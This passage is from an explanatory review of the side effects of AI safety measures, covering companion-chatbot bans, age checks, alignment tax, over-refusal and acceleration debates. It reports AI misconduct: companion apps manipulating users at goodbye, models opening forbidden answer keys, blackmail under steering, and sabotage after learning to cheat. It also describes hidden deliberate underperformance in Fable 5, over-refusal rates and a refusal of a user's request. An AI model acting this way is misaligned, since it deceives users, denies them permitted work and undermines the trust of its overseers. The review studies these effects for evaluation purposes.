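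### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced that problem with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI removed the model when GPT-5 came out, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The replacement was only partly a safety measure, but OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In September 2025, OpenAI also confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

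The evidence about side effects is almost entirely user testimony. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Many of the users valued a relationship they had built with the model over a long time and doubted that another model could replace it. One user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. Such accounts are serious evidence that some people suffered a real loss. But the hashtag was a campaign to keep the model, so the posts leave out people who felt better without it or never noticed the change.

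In March 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reported that no published study had tested the claims behind the campaign. The paper compares the psychological safety of successive models, which can show whether the new model answers distressed people better, but not how the people who lost the old one are doing.

### Character.AI's ban for minors

On Character.AI, people chat with characters that other users have created. In October 2025, after several parents had sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit each week. Minors could still make short videos and stories with the characters. Metz, in *Character.AI Chat Ban*, quotes Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, on the effects of long, open-ended chats: "We don't know whether they're good or bad." The ban was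 therefore a precaution, and the company did not claim to have measured a benefit.

The best evidence of what teenagers lost comes from before the ban. In Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, researchers summarise their analysis of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official community. Some teenagers used characters from books for comfort during their periods or for a pep talk before a maths test, and one wrote a three-book saga. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. They also found comfort, along with dependence, disruption to schoolwork and social life, and grief even among users who knew the companion was artificial.

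No published study appears to have followed these teenagers after November 2025. They may have turned to friends, to other chatbots or to nobody.

Some teenagers may have claimed to be adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), the full study of the community posts, reports that it was easy to sign up with a false age. Character.AI already gave minors a separate model with more restrictions, so teenagers who switch to adult accounts lose those protections. Suppose that 100 teenagers use the restricted version, and that after the ban 80 stop and 20 open adult accounts. If the adult version is five times as risky per user, the total risk stays the same (20 × 5 = 100). The ban reduces the total only if the adult version is less than five times as risky, or if better age checks keep some of the 20 out.

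Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but this was not clearly a side effect of the ban. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which court papers attributed to computing and staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. If no buyer comes forward, about 12 million people could lose their companions at once. A sale would also put users' privacy at risk, because the company's policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts in connection with one, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

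### Age prediction and parental alerts in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and announced automatic age prediction in January 2026. The prediction uses signals such as account age, the times of day someone is active and the topics they discuss. In August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers, and promised "stronger built-in safety protections".

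The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* checked this promise. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and gets some of its funding from the AI industry. Its testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch it failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary. Parents got no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

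These results show that several safeguards did not work as a parent would expect. They don't show whether teenagers became safer, because the testers only posed as teenagers. The institute also says some protections got worse after the launch, but OpenAI may have changed something else in the same weeks. Running the prompts on adult accounts at the same time would have helped rule that out.

A chatbot can also make the opposite error and refer users who don't need help. If it gave a helpline number in every reply, it would miss no one who needed a referral, but teenagers would soon stop reading the number. Parental alerts involve the same tradeoff. Waiting for weeks of chat history before alerting parents presumably reduces false alarms, but the alert would come too late for a teenager who describes a suicide plan in her first conversation.

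During days of testing, ChatGPT's age prediction never switched accounts registered to adults to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A more sensitive system would catch more minors but also wrongly restrict more adults. If 50,000 of 1,000,000 accounts registered to adults belonged to minors, a system that caught 80 percent of the minors and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the adults would restrict 40,000 minors and 28,500 adults. Those adults would have to accept a product designed for children or prove their age, which creates a privacy risk. Character.AI uses an outside identity-verification company for its age checks. When Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers in early 2026, it also withdrew them from self-declared adults whom its software took for minors, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*.

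The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. That would have a large side effect, because most teenagers use AI for purposes other than emotional support. In a Pew survey cited by Business Standard, 57 percent used it to find information and 54 percent for homework, but only 12 percent for emotional support or advice. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from a technology policy think tank, opposes blanket bans and age verification and recommends parental controls and targeted safeguards instead. The institute's findings also raise doubts about this approach, since parental alerts were among the features that failed.

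### Randomised trials of companion chatbots

In the trials so far, the average effects of companion chatbots on users are mostly small or uncertain. These results give little reason to expect that restricting the chatbots would greatly help or harm the average user.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those with the warmer versions scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale of separation distress, the sadness they felt when conversations ended. This sadness rose in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The warmer versions were at first 11 points more engaging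 than the colder ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

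The clearest benefit is short-lived relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long experiment, average loneliness fell by about 7.6 points, from 36.6, after a chatbot session. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, possibly because participants found the daily check-ins caring. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include both a very large reduction and a large increase.

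These trials are a poor guide to the effects of a ban. They didn't focus on teenagers or people in crisis, and most participants had no attachment to the chatbot they were given. A ban takes a companion away from people who may have confided in it for years, and stopping may not have the opposite effect of starting.

Longer studies are observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The link was small; each standard deviation of earlier use predicted a fall in well-being of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations through continued use. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from their friends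 and turned to the chatbot.

### Strong protection or caution

The case for strong protection starts with deaths that families blame on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and four other families brought similar cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. All five families alleged sexually inappropriate exchanges with children. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several such lawsuits in early 2026. A settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but even a small chance that it did is a strong reason to act when the users are children.

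Some companies also design their products to make leaving difficult. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research in which many companion apps responded to a goodbye with emotional manipulation, which increased users' engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. There is also little evidence that companions help people in crisis. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, finds more trials of chatbots built to deliver therapy than of companions.

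These protections call for caution because some users have little other support. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by teenagers and parents, and finds that teenagers mention emotional support more than any other benefit. One teenager recognised with a chatbot's help that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. But one parent in the same study found that a chatbot had taught their child how to hide an eating disorder. The average effect could be near zero even if chatbots greatly help some users and greatly harm others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, but notes that systematic studies are lacking.

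Stopping manipulative messages when users say goodbye and sexual role-play with minors removes a clear danger and probably takes little support away from users. Ending all open-ended chat is harder to justify on present evidence, especially if it happens suddenly and nobody checks on the users who relied on it most.

### Which outcomes to follow, and for how long

A full evaluation would have to cover at least three periods, because the harms of losing a companion probably come sooner than the benefits.

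| Period | Outcomes to follow |
|---|---|
| First month | Acute distress, self-harm, emergency visits and calls to helplines. Negative posts about Replika stayed unusually common for nearly a month. |
| Up to six months | Moves to other chatbots or false adult accounts, sleep, schoolwork, and adults wrongly treated as minors |
| A year or more | Loneliness, time with friends, dependence, suicide attempts, and thefts of identity documents |

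Detecting effects on the gravest outcomes requires very large samples. If 2 percent of the teenagers on a platform attempted suicide each year and a measure reduced this to 1.8 percent, an evaluator would need more than 70,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Character.AI could have studied at least the early effects of its ban by ending different users' access on randomly chosen dates over several months.

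The evaluator would also have to stay in touch with people after they stop using the chatbot, because the company's logs of their use end at that point. Zhang and colleagues lost 63 percent of their participants within about a year, and those lost may include both the people who did best without the chatbot and those who did worst.

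## How safety training changes the rest of a model's behaviour

Safety training, unlike a filter in front of a chatbot, changes the model itself, usually by having it imitate good answers to dangerous requests or by rewarding it for giving them. This can also change how the model handles harmless requests.

One reason safety training changes a model's other behaviour is that the model uses many of the same weights, or parameters, for different tasks. Imagine a model with only two parameters that gets better at mathematics when the first one rises. If safety training lowers the first and raises the second, the model may become safer, but it also gets worse at mathematics. Ordinary training can damage safety in the same way. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on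 harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

Models also generalise from their training examples. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used multiple-choice questions to train models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models then took that side in free-form answers and on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Safety training depends on this kind of generalisation, because nobody can list every dangerous request in advance. But a model can also learn something its developers didn't intend, such as to refuse any question about poison.

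### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the loss of performance, speed or money that comes with making a model safer. Most of the research measures only performance. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

$$T = \max\left(0,\; J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}}\right)$$

where *J* is the model's average score on reasoning tasks. A model that drops from 65 to 61 pays a tax of 4 points, and a model that improves pays nothing. Because the formula ignores improvements, it can turn noise into a tax. If safety training has no effect on reasoning but the measured score moves up or down by 2 points at random, the average tax comes out at 1 point. It is safer to report the change with its sign.

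The idea of a tax appeared in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A few months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They studied InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The model got worse at some tests of reading comprehension and common sense, and at translating French into English. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text during RLHF greatly reduced these losses, and people liked the answers just as much.

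*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that such training made small models worse at a wide variety of tasks, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. So *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far when it defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes.

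### Losses on reasoning

The largest recent losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. It used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on a smaller model. Sun and colleagues tested a method designed to preserve reasoning, as did *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026).

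| Study | Model | Safety training | Reasoning score | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | Safe answers 38.3% → 99.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, reworded by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | Safe answers 38.3% → 96.3% |
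| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1, an earlier method | 65.5 → 61.5 | Safety score 44.0 → 82.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 → 64.8 | Safety score 44.0 → 92.8 |
| Latif and colleagues | VibeThinker-3B | ESPG | 93.0 → 92.5 | Unsafe answers 15.4% → 9.9% |

The tests differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper can be compared. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers from s1.1-32B but left it worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from, which scored 40.8.

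The smaller loss with SafeChain is less certain. One of the three reasoning tests, a mathematics contest called AIME, has only 30 questions, and the model's score fell from 12 to 9. Those three questions account for almost half of the drop in the average.

Safety training can also make a model less accurate without making it safer. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on hard science questions from 49.5 to 41.4 percent, while the share of harmful answers barely changed, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

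Even the gains in the table are only surrogate outcomes. One of Huang and colleagues' example "harmful" questions asks for the f-word in Spanish, and refusing to answer it protects hardly anyone.

Xie and colleagues suspect that much of the damage comes from training a model on text that other models or people wrote, which pulls it away from its own way of reasoning. They had s1.1-7B reword the safety examples before training it on them. This recovered 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal but only 3 of the 17 lost with STAR-1's dataset, so unfamiliar wording is probably not the whole explanation.

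### Methods that reduce the tax

Sun and colleagues compare the direction in which a training step would improve safety with the direction that would improve reasoning. When the two directions conflict, the researchers remove the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning. For example, suppose a safety step would lower one parameter by 3 and raise another by 4. If lowering the first harms reasoning and raising the second doesn't affect it, they keep only the second change. The model makes a little less progress on safety but keeps its mathematical ability. The method fully protects reasoning only when steps are very small, so some damage can still build up.

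The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points on reasoning, while models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters gained about 1.5 and 0.5. (One extra AIME question is enough to account for the larger model's gain.)

But the paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax holds only if the tax is defined as covering only reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests in three over-refusal tests, up from 4.7 percent before training. Extra training on harmless requests lowered this to 22.3 percent, still almost five times the original rate.

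Latif and colleagues make 30 slightly different copies of a model by adding random noise to its parameters. They score each copy's answers for safety and helpfulness, then move the model towards the better copies, while a penalty pulls it back towards its starting point. After this training, VibeThinker-3B solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems than before. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet properly tested for over-refusal.

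An even simpler remedy is to average the model's parameters from before and after training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that this gave the best trade-off of the methods it compared.

### Diversity and calibration

Training on human preferences can also make a model's answers less varied. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority's preference. In theory, the trained model's probability of giving answer *y* is

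$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward and β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. A standard reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, at the top of the usual range, the odds of A become about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A 98 percent of the time. That is excellent if B is a bomb recipe, but not if A and B are two reasonable opinions about divorce.

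Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and compared the answers' meanings. The two main versions of the finished model kept 38 and 34 percent of the original diversity.

Some of that loss is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison with only correct answers. About 83 percent of the loss remained in an instruction-following test, but only 38 percent in a programming test. The training stages they studied teach helpfulness and reasoning as well as safety, so we can't tell from these figures how much diversity safety training removes by itself.

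A model that nearly always takes one side by default may still be able to take the other when a user asks. Dierking and colleagues found that this ability declined as training continued, mostly because the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the side they were told to take. Training them only to recognise the two sides restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default. A developer may therefore be able to keep a firm default without making the model inflexible.

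*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model states 80 percent confidence in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. If a model states 95 percent confidence but is right 60 percent of the time, users can't tell from its stated confidence which answers to check. *Diverse Preference Learning* cites 2023 research that found that models trained on human preferences tend to be confident whether or not they are right. This makes sense, because training that pushes probability towards one answer raises confidence without adding knowledge. But the evidence predates current models and does not isolate the effect of safety training, so developers need to measure calibration again.

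### A before-and-after test battery

A developer can look for all these side effects by running the same battery of tests before and after one change.

1. Fix the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the test conditions. When Latif and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models without changing any parameters, the share of unsafe answers rose by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points.
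2. Apply one intervention. It also helps to train a second copy on the same amount of harmless text, as a kind of placebo, because any fine-tuning can change a model.
3. Run tests of the target behaviour and of everything else that matters, such as reasoning, over-refusal, diversity and calibration. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compares training methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity, using both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.
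4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which control its random choices, and collect several answers to each prompt.
5. Repeat the whole process with weaker and stronger versions of the intervention, and plot safety against performance.

Results from Latif and colleagues show why the fourth step matters. They tested the same models twice with one answer per prompt, and a rival training method appeared to raise the share of unsafe answers by 3 percentage points in one test and lower it by 5.5 in the other. They based their main results on eight answers per prompt but trained each model only once, so their error bars leave out the variation between training runs.

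The plot in the last step shows how much capability the model loses with each further gain in safety. In the *Safety Tax* results, going from no safety training to SafeChain cut harmful answers by about 30 percentage points and lowered reasoning scores by 7 points. Going from SafeChain to DirectRefusal cut harmful answers by another 30 points and lowered reasoning scores by a further 24. This is only a rough curve, because SafeChain and DirectRefusal are different datasets.

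Curves also make comparisons between methods fairer. A model may lose little reasoning ability simply because it received little safety training, so developers should compare methods at the same level of safety.

### Tests for desperation, anxiety and complacency

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, want developers to also test for changes in functional welfare. They use this term for behaviour that resembles signs of high or low welfare in people and animals, and that varies with the model's internal representation of how well it is achieving its goals. A model could have functional welfare without feeling anything. They point out that training a model to be more averse to risk, for example, might also leave it more desperate, anxious or complacent.

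They think it matters for safety because it may help predict misbehaviour. In earlier research they cite, artificially strengthening a model's internal pattern for desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22 to 72 percent.

Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Another AI model rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10. The average was 4.6 after four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests and 0.3 in matched conversations without rejections. In a separate test, the researchers gave Gemma a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65 percent of cases after seven rejections and in 49 percent after seven neutral replies.

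The researchers then tried to reduce the frustration by training one version of the model on 6,000 of its own correct mathematics solutions, narrated calmly, and on 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. This cut the rise in frustration by 1.8 points. When given identical conversations to continue, the retrained model misbehaved 18.5 percentage points less often than the original.

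Training the model to have a joyful personality reduced frustration even more, by 2.1 points, but it also reduced the share of planted errors the model caught from 40.5 to 24.5 percent. A developer who measured only frustration would have chosen the joyful model and missed the drop in error detection.

All of these experiments used one model, and the researchers trained the joyful version only once. Slightly strengthening Gemma's pattern for desperation did not increase misbehaviour, so it is unclear whether the internal state causes the rule-breaking or merely accompanies it. The experiments also used training designed to change functional welfare, so they don't show whether ordinary safety training makes models desperate or complacent.

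Some authors also count effects on the AI system's own welfare. They argue that there is a realistic possibility of AI systems being conscious, in which case their suffering would matter morally. Any suffering caused by training would then count towards the total effect, even if no user noticed a difference. Some of these authors think safety and welfare may conflict, since many safety tests deceive the model about its situation. Sceptics reply that developers' choices in shaping a model can create or remove signs of welfare without revealing how the model really fares.

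### Whether strict misuse training causes misaligned behaviour

In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simeon_c (2026) argues that strict training against misuse can cause misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the wishes of its users or developers. On this account, a model can withstand persistent, sophisticated misuse attempts only by becoming extremely suspicious of anything near the forbidden subject, and it then acts against honest users too. simeon_c would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, but wants experiments first.

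This hypothesis is based largely on one incident, in which an AI system would not do what the author's co-founder wanted. Narrow training could plausibly have such broad effects. Jhaveri and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had learned to cheat on training tasks went on to commit sabotage. But those models had learned something bad, whereas misuse training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The post also points out that AI incidents cluster around cybersecurity, but a simpler explanation is that agents doing this work often have hacking tools and hard targets.

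The first of the post's three proposed studies would order prompts from close to cybersecurity to obviously unrelated, and check whether misaligned behaviour rises steeply near the forbidden subject. A steep rise would not by itself show that misuse training was responsible. To test that, researchers would need the post's most demanding study, which combines models with weaker or stronger built-in safeguards with filters that range from none to very strict. Suppose a strictly trained model misbehaves in 10 percent of cybersecurity tasks and 2 percent of other tasks. If a lightly trained copy has the same two rates, the strict training isn't the cause. If the copy misbehaves in 2 percent of both kinds of task, the strict training probably is the cause.

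In the remaining study, AI companies would estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If the share is above half, simeon_c would remove the cybersecurity safeguards built into the models. But this share measures how often attackers get past the safeguards and leaves out the attacks that the safeguards prevent. If the companies' models were used in 60 of 100 attacks, and the safeguards had stopped another 200, removing the safeguards could triple the number of attacks.

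## Whether safety work speeds up or slows down AI capabilities

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability (the alignment tax), but safety research can also speed up AI progress as a whole. If a new training method turns an erratic text generator into a product people will pay for, the developer has more money to build the next model, and dangerous abilities may arrive sooner, leaving researchers less time to prepare. Other safety work slows AI progress, so an evaluator needs to look for effects in both directions.

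### How safety work speeds AI up

Safety work most directly speeds up AI capabilities when it makes a product usable. A chatbot that insults its users or ignores their instructions is unsafe and hard to sell, and the same training can fix both problems.

Tools for seeing how a model works can also speed up capabilities. Researchers who look inside a model for signs of deception might discover why it makes mistakes in long calculations, and their colleagues can use that to build a more capable model.

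Safety tests can also become targets for capabilities work. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to support experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers now quote GPQA scores to show how capable their models are, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores correlate closely with general ability.

Concern about safety also brings people and money into AI. A student who is worried about catastrophe may learn to train large models and later take a job making them more powerful. The same concern contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be the largest effect, but it is very hard to measure because nobody knows which companies would have taken the place of these three.

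Finally, solving a safety problem can remove a reason to delay deployment. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, includes Wei Dai's argument about "legible" problems, meaning those that company leaders and officials can understand. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while such a problem is visibly unsolved, so solving it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't notice. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

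Anthropic's broad biology filter fits this argument, since the company says it would otherwise have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months. But the argument fails when a company would have released its model anyway, because solving the problem then makes the model safer without changing its release date.

### How safety work slows AI down

Safety research uses chips and engineers that could have gone into building stronger models. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured for research on controlling superhuman AI. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety during one week of 2026. Gan (2026) cites both figures in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and notes that the second relies on best-effort labels.

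Companies also withhold models. Anthropic initially refused to release its Mythos model to the public, according to Futurism, and launched Fable 5, which is based on it, months later. Delaying public access may not slow research much, because the company's own staff can keep using the model and chips that would have served customers are free for other work.

A company can also refuse to help other people do AI research, which Anthropic tried when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026.

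### Fable 5's hidden limits

Days before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their successors, which it said might increase the risk of people losing control. As a measure against this, Fable 5 was designed to be less helpful when users asked for help with frontier development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. The methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activations and making small adjustments to its parameters, according to Anthropic's technical document on the model, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

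Anthropic chose not to tell users when these limits applied, unlike with its biology and cybersecurity classifiers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that enforcing the ban this way would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

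Researchers were angry. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, complained that the filters were already interfering with its work on running models efficiently. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Within days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off". It said flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

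Making the limits visible probably weakened them. A developer who sees a notice can switch to a rival's model in minutes, but may lose days to mediocre advice without knowing why it is mediocre. But hidden limits would also have misled people who weren't competing with anyone. A university group testing a safer way to train models might have followed the bad advice and wrongly concluded that its idea didn't work.

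We can't tell from the 0.03 percent figure how much the limits slowed AI in either form, because one answer about a training system can matter more than a million about cooking. If Anthropic's own researchers could use the model without the limits, then the limits would have affected who was ahead more than how fast the leader progressed.

### Christiano's defence of human feedback

The longest-running dispute over acceleration concerns RLHF (training on human feedback). Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted to make AI safer. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, responds to people who thought this work had done more harm than good.

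He saw RLHF as a basic solution that researchers had to build before they could study harder problems. He expected it to have problems when people can't judge whether an AI system's actions are good. Several proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical components as RLHF. It is also easier to convince others that RLHF fails in some way once they can watch it fail.

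Christiano argued that RLHF research had sped up AI capabilities only a little. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He added that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

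He doubted that avoiding RLHF would have given people useful extra time anyway, because they would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster once they noticed their mistake. He said that keeping AI unhelpful in order to slow it down was like lobbying against a better tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

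### The case against it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the opposing case in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view, ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

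Habryka also denied that others would soon have done the same. He said that no other capabilities-focused company had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that people could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He had also seen comparisons of two successive OpenAI models, only the later of which used RLHF, that suggested a real but modest improvement. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might differ in other ways, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

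Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by a week or two if it applied to total investment, and by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

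But Habryka thought this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary spending on AI, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If we apply his multiplier to Christiano's estimate of a week or two, the acceleration becomes 3 to 10 weeks.

### What later events settle

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. ChatGPT's growth showed that a good chatbot was a very important product, but not how much of its success was due to RLHF.

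Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for its hostile replies, may be a better test. Based on another commenter's guess, Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the best available alternative to RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". If the guess was right, Sydney is good evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

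By September 2023, RLHF was a key part of training leading models at several companies. So it did become commercially important, which Christiano had also expected. We can't tell from the rapid adoption whether these companies would have developed RLHF without the early safety work, or whether they copied it because OpenAI had shown that it worked.

One commenter pointed out that if the acceleration doesn't count because others would have done the work anyway, the safety benefit doesn't seem to count either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. He is right, but an evaluator then has to apply the same reasoning to both effects. If the early work made RLHF available a year sooner, it should get credit for one year of safer models and blame for whatever acceleration that year caused.

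### Safety scores that follow general ability

Developers can also spend money on capabilities and call it safety work. If a safety test mostly measures general ability, the easiest way to improve the score is to train a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety.

To find out which tests are vulnerable, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

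$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_j v_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model *i*'s standardised score on test *j*, and $v_j$ is the weight of that test. This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models.

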